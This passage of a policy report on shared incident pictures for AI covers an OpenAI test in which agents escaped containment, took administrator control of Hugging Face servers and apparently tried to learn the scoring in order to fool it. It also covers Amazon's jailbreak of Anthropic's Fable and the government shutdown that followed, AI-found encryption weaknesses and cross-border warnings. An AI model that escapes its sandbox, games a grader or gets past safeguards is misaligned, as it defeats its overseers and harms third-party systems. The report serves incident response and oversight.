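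Better information could not have fixed the weak containment. All the agents could reach the same software server, so a flaw in it gave them a way out. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June knew that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but they let the test continue. They may have thought this was normal in a hacking test. An entry in a shared picture doesn't help if its readers have no rule for when to stop a test. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

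Recovery took longer than the first announcements suggested. On 19 July agents regained control of the server using material that earlier agents had left there. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of internal models involved, but six days later they found and shut down another version. An entry in the shared picture at that stage should therefore refer to "all known copies" and give the date of the last search.

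Early public accounts also needed correction. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and corrected part of it three days later, including its statements about third parties. Dubach considers Hugging Face's first notice, which left open the effects on customers, appropriately uncertain.

Accounts of the agents' motive also differed. The Decoder reported in July that the agents broke in to steal answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring program. An official who relied on The Decoder's account might have warned only the websites that host test answers.

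For their review, Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, although they report that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note in the text. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so the public has only the company's own account of the decisions on 27 June and 7 July. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

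### Mythos and Fable go offline

In June officials had a warning about a specific danger but no agreed way to check the warning before they acted. The times below come mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date (2026, Washington time) | What happened | What each side knew |
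|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | A source close to Anthropic says the government had notice and did not object |
| By 11 June | Amazon researchers get past some of Fable's safeguards | Amazon tells Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and the Treasury Secretary | Officials learn of the jailbreak |
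| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source | The source says Anthropic got no details of the threat |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrives | The letter doesn't specify the security concern |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic takes the models offline | Customers find out |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos again | Both sides have tested new safeguards |
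| 30 June | The government lifts the controls; Fable returns the next day | Anthropic publishes its account |

The order was an export control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Recording this limitation in a shared picture would not have changed the government's mind. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it, Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

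Before the order, the NSA reviewed the jailbreak and thought Fable's safeguards could be stripped away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were less of a concern because they did not reach Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

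Anthropic argued that the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could reproduce it. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the Amazon report, said its researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask.

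The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico, describes about 24 hours in which senior officials tried to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person close to the company says officials first asked for Amodei around noon on 12 June and reached him within 75 minutes. A shared log of calls and evidence would at least have settled this disagreement.

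The entry most likely to have changed the decision was the result of a test of whether Amazon's method could get Mythos's hacking ability out of Fable. The government's concern was that Fable contained this ability behind a layer of safeguards. If testers had got it out, a quick shutdown would have been easy to defend, whatever weaker models could do. If they had got only what a free model offers, officials could have given Anthropic a few days to fix the problem while the model stayed online. The NSA's review may have included such a test, but the government does not appear to have published one.

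Accounts of the repair differ too. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still miss the technique that worries officials. The final version of the safeguards blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

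The warning reached the government partly by chance. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a call officials had arranged to discuss something else. He also said he was worried about all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Axios adds that at least five other companies called senior officials by the next morning. A fusion team could have asked whether those companies had done their own tests or were repeating Amazon's. It could also have presented Anthropic's reply alongside Amazon's report.

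An up-to-date list of who had access to Mythos might have prevented some of the distrust. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the government approved 111 trusted organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Fortune (2026) also listed unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order. If officials had seen each new name before Anthropic granted access, they could have objected to one company instead of losing confidence in the whole list.

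Shared facts could not have settled who had the right to decide. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed export controls for AI systems that the public uses online. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statute to set out a transparent process for doing so.

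Other developers could not tell what standard applied to them. OpenAI had its new model, GPT-5.6, on hold in early July and could not see what Anthropic was discussing with the White House. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Officials would have to set a threshold before a common operating picture could record it and show which models exceed it.

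### Britain's own incident

The summer's agent incidents that Narayan described to Parliament in September included one at AISI itself. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and they did things it had not intended. After it detected the problem, AISI stopped all relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is taking advice from the National Cyber Security Centre on how to isolate agents better.

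AISI would normally help the compilers of a British operating picture judge how serious an agent's behaviour was, but it shouldn't be the only judge of its own incidents. The National Cyber Security Centre could assess those instead, with access to AISI's logs.

Narayan also said that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". OpenAI's findings partly support him. The company estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, and a system may do worse against behaviour nobody has seen before. Somani and colleagues are less confident than Narayan. They consider ordinary cybersecurity tools essential against a loss of control, but possibly insufficient.

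The claim also depends on people acting on the alerts. OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert on 27 June, but the test continued. Narayan himself told Parliament that the affected organisations had met their countries' cybersecurity standards. The standards may therefore need to change, or inspectors may need to check that companies use the controls they have.

The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build an "agentic AI incident response capability". Narayan's statement doesn't give the split between them or a completion date. In October the Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving agents could unfold "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments normally handle. The government is also considering whether to cover loss of control in its cybersecurity bill.

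The new capability will need staff who can read an agent's logs and who have the authority to act on what they find. The Hugging Face timeline would make a good exercise for them. Trainers could give one team the alert of 27 June and another the victim's evidence of 16 July, and measure how long the teams take to connect the two.

### When an incident is faster than the deadline

OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face later recovered roughly 17,600 actions spanning four and a half days, an average of nearly three a minute. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026), but defenders still had to work out which ones mattered.

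Legal deadlines for incident reports are too long to keep a shared picture current during an incident. Suppose OpenAI had noticed the intrusion at 4:07 p.m. (UTC) on 11 July, when its agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. A report due in 24 hours could have arrived after the agents had gained administrator control. A 72-hour report could have arrived a day after their last recorded action, and a 15-day report on 26 July. Most deadlines start only when a company discovers the incident, and OpenAI didn't actually connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July.

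Responders have to complete several steps before the attacker finishes:

response time = detection + notification + decision + containment

Suppose an agent needs 13 hours to take over a hospital's network. Staff detect it after two hours, the developer hears about it 24 hours later, a manager takes four hours to decide what to do, and engineers need one hour to cut the agent off. That takes 31 hours in total, so the agent is cut off 18 hours after the takeover. If the hospital tells the developer half an hour after detecting the agent, the total falls to 7.5 hours, which is soon enough to prevent the takeover. But if nobody with authority is on duty and the decision takes 12 hours, the total rises to 15.5 hours, which is too late.

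The first warning should therefore be very short. It could give the model, what the agent is doing, whether it is still running and a telephone number. The full report could follow by the legal deadline. Within minutes, a fusion team could send the warning, marked as unconfirmed, to every organisation that uses the same agent.

Some decisions also need a default. OpenAI's 30-minute rule seems right for tests, because an unnecessary pause wastes only some time and computing power. Recalling a public model is much more disruptive. Fable had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic, when it was withdrawn, and the withdrawal of Mythos took a tool away from network defenders. For a public model, a better default would be to block the dangerous function or suspend the suspicious accounts first, while testers check whether the whole model has to be withdrawn. At the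 hospital, the night manager should be able to disconnect the maintenance agent without waiting for approval.

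## Why is the picture hard to share between governments?

An AI agent that attacks a British hospital may belong to an American developer, run on computers in Ireland and later attack a clinic in Canada. Each of the four governments would hold part of the evidence and might have reasons to keep it private. Most of those reasons came up in December 2026, when the United States had to decide how much to tell other countries about weaknesses in encryption that they all use.

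### Weaknesses in shared mathematics

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies explain that the flaws have always existed in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A patch can't fix them, so users of the affected methods have to switch to others. The companies recommend post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods rest on different principles and don't share the weaknesses.

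The companies told the US government about the findings, consulted it on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to them. They have not published their methods or named the algorithms. A ministry in Kenya may well use the same algorithms as a bank in New York, but it can't tell from the statement which of its systems may be affected.

Anthropic had been more open about earlier discoveries. It described the first in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed the second to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it.

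| Finding (2026) | Danger to systems in use | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the cipher AES (July) | None at present | Details of both attacks |
| Theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods (30 November) | None at present | The results, for others to check |
| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use (2–5 December) | Not immediate, according to the companies | That the weaknesses exist |

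Some other governments know more than the public. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard about the December discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. Australian agencies also urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*), as did Germany's federal cyber agency. Their advice doesn't show whether they knew the details, since they could have based it on the American warning alone.

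### Should the United States have told other countries more?

The best argument for restricting access to the method is that the switch to the new standards will take years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and US agencies have until 2035 to finish. If the companies published the method now, attackers could use it for much of that time. Defenders can install the new standards without knowing how the attack works.

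Secrets are also harder to keep when more people know them. Suppose each government that learns the method has a 1% chance of leaking it. The method then has about a 95% chance of staying secret if five governments know it (0.99^5), but only about a 15% chance if 190 do.

But secrecy helps only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months, and they acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument supports continued research, but it also implies that other countries may have little time to prepare.

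Attackers can record encrypted messages today and read them later, which the NSA says adversaries are already preparing to do. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule for quantum computers works here too. Some data will be exposed if:

years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until attackers can break the encryption

Suppose attackers will be able to read a ministry's messages in five years, each message must stay secret for two years after it is sent, and the switch takes three years. If the ministry starts now, it finishes just in time. If it waits a year because a warning was vague, messages sent in the final year before the switch is finished will still be sensitive when attackers become able to read them.

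The same rule helps explain two American statements of 2 December that seemed to conflict. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. Both can be true, because a military secret may need protection for decades and a card payment only for minutes. Still, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the statements left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger. The price of bitcoin plunged that week.

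Vague warnings also make it hard for other governments to set deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI know the details and brought their own switch forward by several years, while the NCSC, which knows at least some of them, kept its 2030 deadline. An official in Brazil can't tell whether the companies are being unusually careful or Britain is moving too slowly.

On balance, the companies seem right to keep the method secret, but the case for hiding the algorithms' names from other governments is weaker. Most public-key cryptography in use rests on a few well-known mathematical problems, so a name would probably narrow a capable attacker's search only a little. It would help defenders much more, because they could replace the affected systems first.

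### Classified sources and export controls

Intelligence partners usually need the sender's permission to pass on a report. Whitehouse followed this principle when he described questions about who made the discovery and why its details were secret as "for NSA". Britain could therefore know which algorithms are affected but be unable to tell Germany.

Tear lines help, but readers may look for hidden meaning in the text below them. An NSA technical advisory works much like such a text, giving steps to take without describing the discovery. It tells administrators to flag any elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption, except two named versions, according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026). Matishak and Martin point out that the flagged methods were not approved for US national security systems anyway, and that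 the NSA did not describe them as broken. Without that context, the list could look like a clue to the secret. A sentence explaining why each item was on the list would have prevented some of the speculation.

Giving staff security clearances is another partial remedy. A single health ministry official cleared to read the full report could decide which hospital systems to replace first without explaining why. But countries don't automatically accept one another's clearances, and many have no agreement with the United States to exchange secret material.

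Export controls can stop governments from sharing even unclassified information, because showing technical data to a foreign official may legally count as an export. On its face, the June order against Anthropic would have stopped a British tester at AISI from using Mythos or Fable without a licence. Governments could issue standing licences to named allied institutes for specified tests, so that staff don't have to apply during an emergency. American rules already exempt some exports to cooperating governments. Standing licences would do little for countries outside the alliance, which the controls are partly meant to exclude.

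### Trade secrets and competition law

A developer may give a government information on the condition that the government doesn't share it. Developers may be especially worried about sharing with foreign governments that support their competitors. For example, if CAISI sent Heron 4's full test records to a country that funds its own AI developer, the competitor might learn how Heron 4 plans an attack.

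Officials can reduce the risk by sending a test's conclusion without its method. "Heron 4 can break into this type of remote-access server without help" is enough information for a foreign hospital to disconnect the server. But the recipient can't repeat the test, so it has to trust the result.

Competition law can also make sharing harder. Suppose Heron 4's developer and a European competitor tell an international centre that both will delay new models by two weeks while hospitals repair a flaw. Officials may welcome the delay, but a competition authority could treat this as an agreement between competitors to restrict supply. An exemption in one country wouldn't bind the authority in another. Each developer could instead report only to its own government, which would pass on the safety facts and leave out prices, customers and release plans. Competition authorities could also publish joint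 guidance on which exchanges they would accept.

### Different definitions, unequal access and unequal expertise

Governments can exchange reports freely and still misunderstand one another because they define terms differently. A break-in by an escaped AI agent that cost $20 million might be a reportable incident in the EU but not in California. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines "frontier AI" by capability and includes robots built on advanced models, while the American state laws define it by computing power. If China and California each reported five frontier models, nobody could safely compare the two figures.

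The simplest remedy is for governments to share what happened before they share how they classify it. "An agent left a test environment and read customer records at another company" means the same thing under any law. Qiao and colleagues recommend building on the OECD's common reporting framework, which lets countries keep their own rules while recording compatible information.

Governments have unequal access to models because most of the leading developers are based in a few countries. Other governments may have to wait for the public release, which can come weeks after the home government's tests. An institute with access could run tests for them. Canada, for example, could write a test based on its electricity grid, and AISI could run it on Heron 4 and return the result. Canada would then learn about its own exposure without receiving the model. The developer would have to agree to this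 arrangement.

Governments also differ in how well they can check what they hear. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtler result, such as a faster attack on a cipher, is much harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but a human expert may still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem. A government with no such expert would have to rely on the NSA's judgment.

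*Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the British prime minister's office endorsed the NSA's assessment. This endorsement is independent evidence only if British cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves. Small countries could borrow specialists from larger ones or share a team, but the specialists would need permission to see the secret material.

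### Fear of advantage and enforcement

Many facts that help a defender would also help an attacker. Officials could use a list of the hospitals that run Heron 2 without a manual backup to call them quickly, but a hostile state could use the same list to choose targets. The NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so other governments may wonder whether it would tell them about a weakness it could exploit. It would help a little to limit how long weaknesses can be kept secret, for example by requiring the NSA to tell allies about any weakness within a set time unless a senior official objects in writing.

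Companies worry more about enforcement. Suppose Heron 4's developer tells AISI about a near miss, and AISI tells the EU's AI Office, which can fine the developer. The developer may tell AISI less next time. AISI could pass on the technical lesson without the company's name, or the two governments could agree beforehand that neither would use shared reports as evidence. Such an agreement would do little if the governments didn't trust each other to keep it.

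### What existing channels exchange

The most detailed recent agreement is between Britain and Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published in October, promises regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. The countries will explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, and will send sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels. This addresses several of the obstacles, but exploring joint tests is a weak commitment, and the announcement sets no deadline for one country to warn the other about an incident.

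AISI and its American counterpart, now CAISI, have worked together since 2024, when they tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Joint tests let each institute check the other's methods on the same model. The encryption warning went through intelligence agencies instead, so even if the institutes work closely together, neither is guaranteed to hear about a secret discovery.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, have run joint tests, including of AI agents. In February 2026 the network published areas of agreement on automated evaluations. This work makes test results easier to compare between countries, but it does not give the network authority to coordinate the response to an emergency.

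The EU already has systems that help governments share information in a crisis. Under its Integrated Political Crisis Response arrangements, which cover any kind of serious crisis, member states post information on a protected platform and EU bodies write joint situation reports. A separate network, EU-CyCLONe, connects national authorities during large cyber incidents. Member states could use both in an AI incident, but these systems would help less before a crisis, when officials need to know which hospitals depend on which models.

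The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reaches the most countries. It released a preliminary report in July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can give a country without its own institute a reliable account of the science. But it reports far too infrequently to keep up with a picture that may change overnight.

### China and the readiness of 24 countries

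China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI risks alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks, although Zhang and colleagues consider the country's preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped.

China also supports international arrangements, at least in principle. Qiao and colleagues describe a chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that called for technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and international mechanisms for managing crises. That month 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. These steps give China places to discuss warnings, but a general call for crisis management doesn't commit it to report an incident inside a Chinese company.

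Qiao and colleagues also assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with frontier AI risks, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. The results suggest that countries are better at watching for risks than at telling one another about them:

| Capability | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risk signals | About two-thirds |
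| Taking part in international mechanisms | More than half |
| Emergency response and review | About 40% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |

Fewer than 30% of 24 countries means at most seven. The true figure could be higher, because an assessment based on public information would miss classified channels like the one between the NSA and the NCSC. It could also be lower, because a published procedure may fail the first time someone uses it at night. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income and only three are lower-middle- or low-income, so the results provide little evidence about the poorest countries. Qiao and colleagues warn against extending the results to countries outside the sample.

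### One picture, linked pictures or a common core

With a full joint picture, governments would put all their entries into one system. An official in Canada could immediately see that the agent attacking a local clinic had attacked a British hospital an hour earlier. But few governments would enter their most sensitive facts if every member could read them. Anyone who broke into the system would also get a list of vulnerable services in every member country.

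Governments could instead keep their own pictures and link them. Britain, for example, would hold the details about its hospitals and answer Canada's questions under agreed rules. This suits close allies, but linking every pair of 24 countries would require 276 separate agreements (24 × 23 / 2). A common format and shared entry numbers would simplify the technical work, but not the negotiations about secrecy. Canada would also have to know that Britain had relevant information before it could ask for it.

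The most realistic arrangement is probably a common core for many countries, with linked pictures among allies who want more detail. The core would contain only a few facts, which every participating government would receive automatically. It would leave out most of what a hospital needs to plan its response, but an official would learn from it that something had happened and whom to call. Qiao and colleagues suggest several parts of this arrangement, including common reporting fields, specialist contact points, agreed criteria for escalation and joint exercises.

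The core could have different versions for allies and rivals:

| Item | Allies | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Contact who answers day and night | Yes | Yes |
| Model involved | Exact version, even if unreleased | Public name, or "unreleased" |
| Whether the agent is running, and how to stop it | Yes | Yes, if it has reached the other country |
| Traces such as server addresses | All relevant ones | Those the other country needs to find the agent |
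| Services affected | Named where necessary | Sector only |
| Test results | Results and some methods | Published results and general safety methods |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Affected algorithms | That a discovery is valid, and which standards remain safe |
| Confidence and time of next update | Yes | Yes |

### How rivals could warn each other

Rivals have a strong reason to exchange at least these facts, because one may mistake the other's accident for an attack. If an agent escaped from an American company's test and started taking over computers in Shanghai, Chinese officials might suspect the US government. If US officials told them that the agent was unauthorised and how to block it, they would have another explanation and could start blocking it.

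Officials who receive the message might not believe it, since a government that had launched an attack could send the same one. The message should therefore include details they can check, such as a server address or a command that stops the agent. If these prove correct, the officials still can't be sure of the sender's intentions, but they can limit the damage while they investigate.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) examines how governments could prepare for such a crisis. One model is the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Chatham House thinks large international meetings would be too slow in an emergency but can establish common language and agreed "red lines" for later use in private channels. It also recommends contacts between technical experts, which proved useful during WannaCry, the malicious software that disrupted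 British hospitals in 2017. Engineers from two countries may be able to agree on how to stop an AI agent while their governments still disagree about who is to blame.

Governments could draft the rules for these exchanges now and adopt them when a crisis makes agreement possible. Chatham House cites an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Negotiators had a full draft years before governments adopted it in 2016. A draft for AI could set the format of the messages and the limits on their use, and leave enforcement until later. The risk is that the crisis unfolds before governments can sign.

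Chatham House's proposal for cross-border teams of technical experts would work mainly among allies. The proposal suggests that the network of AI institutes host the teams, because its members already test models together and some have agreements with developers. Rival governments are unlikely to give such a team access to their computers. They could still practise exchanging messages, using an invented incident so that neither side reveals a real weakness.

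Sharing information about the encryption discoveries would have been a good use of the core. On 2 December, a single message could have told every participating government that the discovery affected cryptography in current use, was separate from the lattice research, left the post-quantum standards intact and posed no immediate threat. Officials and companies published all of this, but in several statements over four days. The message would have revealed nothing about the method, and governments could have used it to brief their banks and hospitals before those institutions heard the rumours.

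## Do shared pictures improve decisions?

Governments would accept the risks of sharing only if a common operating picture helped officials make better decisions. There is no public record of anyone testing whether it does for AI. The evidence comes from older fields, mainly aviation and emergency response.

### A test with fighter aircraft

The clearest measurement comes from the US Air Force. In the mid-1990s it flew more than 12,000 sorties in mock battles to compare two groups of F-15 fighters. One group had only voice radio. The other also had Link 16, a data link that shows the position of every detected aircraft on a screen in each cockpit. Between two and eight F-15s fought an equal or larger number of opponents, and a radar aircraft guided both groups. RAND, which analysed the test in 2005, gives the number of opponents shot down for each F-15 lost:

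| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

The shared picture made the F-15s about 2.6 times as effective, both by day and by night. A controller could describe only about three aircraft every ten seconds by radio, and pilots had to work out the positions in their heads. Wingmen had spent nearly all their time gathering information, but with Link 16 they could attack instead. This explanation is less certain than the result because it is based on a model and conversations with six pilots, and nobody recorded what pilots knew or decided during the fights.

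The result probably carries over best to simple facts about AI, such as which hospitals run a certain model and whether an agent is still active. It probably carries over less well to whether a safeguard will hold against a new attack, because no instrument can measure that as radar measures an aircraft's position. The pilots also belonged to one air force and wanted the same thing, unlike AI companies and their regulators.

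Civil aviation offers a larger but weaker comparison. Since 2020, aircraft in most American airspace have had to broadcast their position, and pilots can choose to install receivers for these broadcasts. *Cyberspace Collaborative Awareness* (Knapp, Atkins and McLaughlin, 2026) reports 53% fewer accidents among small aircraft that broadcast, and 89% fewer fatal accidents among aircraft with receivers. But owners who pay for a receiver may be more careful pilots anyway, so the receiver may not explain the whole difference.

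### How emergency teams use the same facts

Wolbers and Boersma, in *The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking*, observed ten exercises in Dutch field command centres, where police, fire, medical and municipal officers meet during an emergency, and interviewed eight of the officers. The study shows what people do with a shared picture, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the picture improved the response.

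In one exercise, a gunman held a school class hostage. The medical officer asked how old the children were, because a hospital that can easily treat five 17-year-olds may struggle with five 11-year-olds. The other officers cared about how many children were still inside, and the medical officer never got a useful answer. In another exercise, toxic gas from a grounded ship threatened a fishing boat full of injured tourists. The fire officer ordered a water screen against the gas and thought this gave everyone enough time. The medical officer had ambulance crews on the boat and wanted everyone off it at once.

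Wolbers and Boersma conclude that officers using a common operating picture have to negotiate what the facts mean for each service, so it is a mistake to treat the picture as a warehouse from which people just collect facts. This seems likely to apply to AI, where the professions involved differ even more. If an entry lists an AI agent as able to change patient records, a security officer will want to cut off its access, while a ward manager will want to know how test results will then reach her. However, Wolbers and Boersma picked the three exercises they describe in detail because the negotiations were especially clear, so the study doesn't show how common such problems are.

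Uitdewilligen and Waller (2018) coded what crisis teams said in ten-second intervals. According to Psych Safety's *Information Sharing and Decision-Making in Multidisciplinary Crisis Management Teams*, the teams that trainers rated highly spent longer organising the meeting and sharing information, and then decided faster. Highly and poorly rated teams did not differ in how often members shared facts, but in the highly rated teams one member's interpretation more often directly followed another's. Trainers may simply prefer teams that talk things through, but the result suggests that adding entries to a shared picture of AI would do little unless agencies also discussed them.

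American emergency managers want better shared pictures. Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, a report from a US national laboratory, conclude that poor data management hampers these pictures and slows decisions. Specialists worked through two scenarios, an earthquake and a terrorist attack with drones, for a well-staffed city and for a small rural department. The report also builds on three exercises in spring 2025, in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle. Betzsold, Otte and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, describe these as structured brainstorming, in which participants used cards to design technologies they wanted. One of the 13 designs was for real-time shared situational awareness.

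This is good evidence of demand but not of benefit, since nobody compared decisions made with and without the technology. In earlier interviews by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which produced both reports, specialists had asked for better testing, particularly in real emergencies. Barr and colleagues observe that much of what emergency managers know is on paper notes or comes up only in conversation. This applies directly to AI, since a nurse's suspicion about a hospital's AI system would also be missing from the shared picture until somebody typed it in.

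Cybersecurity should be the closest comparison, but there is little measurement of whether shared pictures improve decisions in that field. Knapp and colleagues find that the United States still has no agreed national approach to shared awareness of cyber threats, although efforts began in the 1990s or earlier. They note that companies withdrew from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in late 2023 and early 2024. These withdrawals weaken Easterly's use of the collaborative as evidence that competitors will share information.

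### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert in Manchester. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) found that armed police quickly established there was no gunman in the room where the bomb had exploded, and guarded its entrances. The police commander there thought the room was safe enough for rescuers without special protection, but nobody from his own force or the other services asked for his opinion.

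After the Manchester attack, the emergency services' commanders never gathered in one place, and the people judging the risk lacked information that police inside the venue had. Only one paramedic was in the room during the first 44 minutes. Firefighters reached the venue two hours after the explosion, according to IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response*. The inquiry concluded that one of the dead would probably have survived with a better response, and that a second had a remote chance of surviving. The North West Ambulance Service has admitted that it failed to pass on its situation reports and major incident declarations.

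A shared picture might have changed what happened with a one-sentence entry: "armed police guard every entrance and their commander considers the room safe for rescuers". But it could also have spread a mistake. About 15 minutes after the blast, a police inspector declared Operation Plato, the plan for a terrorist gunman on the loose. *Something went wrong with emergency response to arena attack, inquiry told* (Dambach, 2021) reports that the inspector acted on accounts of gunfire that later proved false. He didn't tell the ambulance or fire services.

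The Independent reported that a lawyer for the police told the inquiry the inspector had kept quiet deliberately, because he believed the rules would have forced paramedics to leave. This was the lawyer's explanation, not a finding. If it was right, an entry that said only "Operation Plato declared" could have led to deaths. An AI incident entry that gives a status such as "breach confirmed" without the evidence has the same weakness, because hospitals might disconnect a system that patients need.

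The inquiry examined a single disaster, so it can't show how often a shared picture helps, but it does show that a procedure isn't enough. The emergency services already had joint principles for sharing information, and had run into similar problems in exercises.

### A single version of the truth?

Constantin reports, citing Politico Europe, that when journalists asked how MI5's new AI centre would work, McCallum said it would give government "a single version of the truth", where different departments might otherwise offer competing views. He has a point, because a minister who hears three estimates of a danger may pick the most convenient one, and a hospital can't follow both advice to disconnect an AI agent and advice to leave it running.

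Knapp and colleagues propose almost the opposite for cyberspace. In their model of "collaborative awareness", nobody holds the whole picture, and each organisation gets enough information to do its own job. This protects trade secrets and intelligence sources, and it spares people information they don't need. They suggest making two versions of sensitive data, a basic one for wide sharing and a detailed one for trusted partners.

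Their own examples show that organisations still need the same facts. On 11 September 2001, the civil aviation authority and the military kept separate radar pictures. One group of fighters flew out over the Atlantic instead of towards Washington because its pilots didn't have the civilian radar tracks. Knapp and colleagues praise position broadcasts, which can reach other pilots without going through a central controller, but these also give every recipient the same facts about an aircraft's position. Both McCallum and Knapp and colleagues could therefore accept a common record of facts, though whether there should also be only one assessment is a harder question.

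Past intelligence failures are a strong argument against relying on one body for the shared picture. In 1973 Israel's military intelligence service dominated national assessments and thought an Egyptian attack unlikely. A lieutenant wrote that Egypt's exercise near the Suez Canal might be cover for war, but his superior didn't pass the report on. Egypt and Syria attacked days later. The official inquiry recommended that other bodies produce assessments too.

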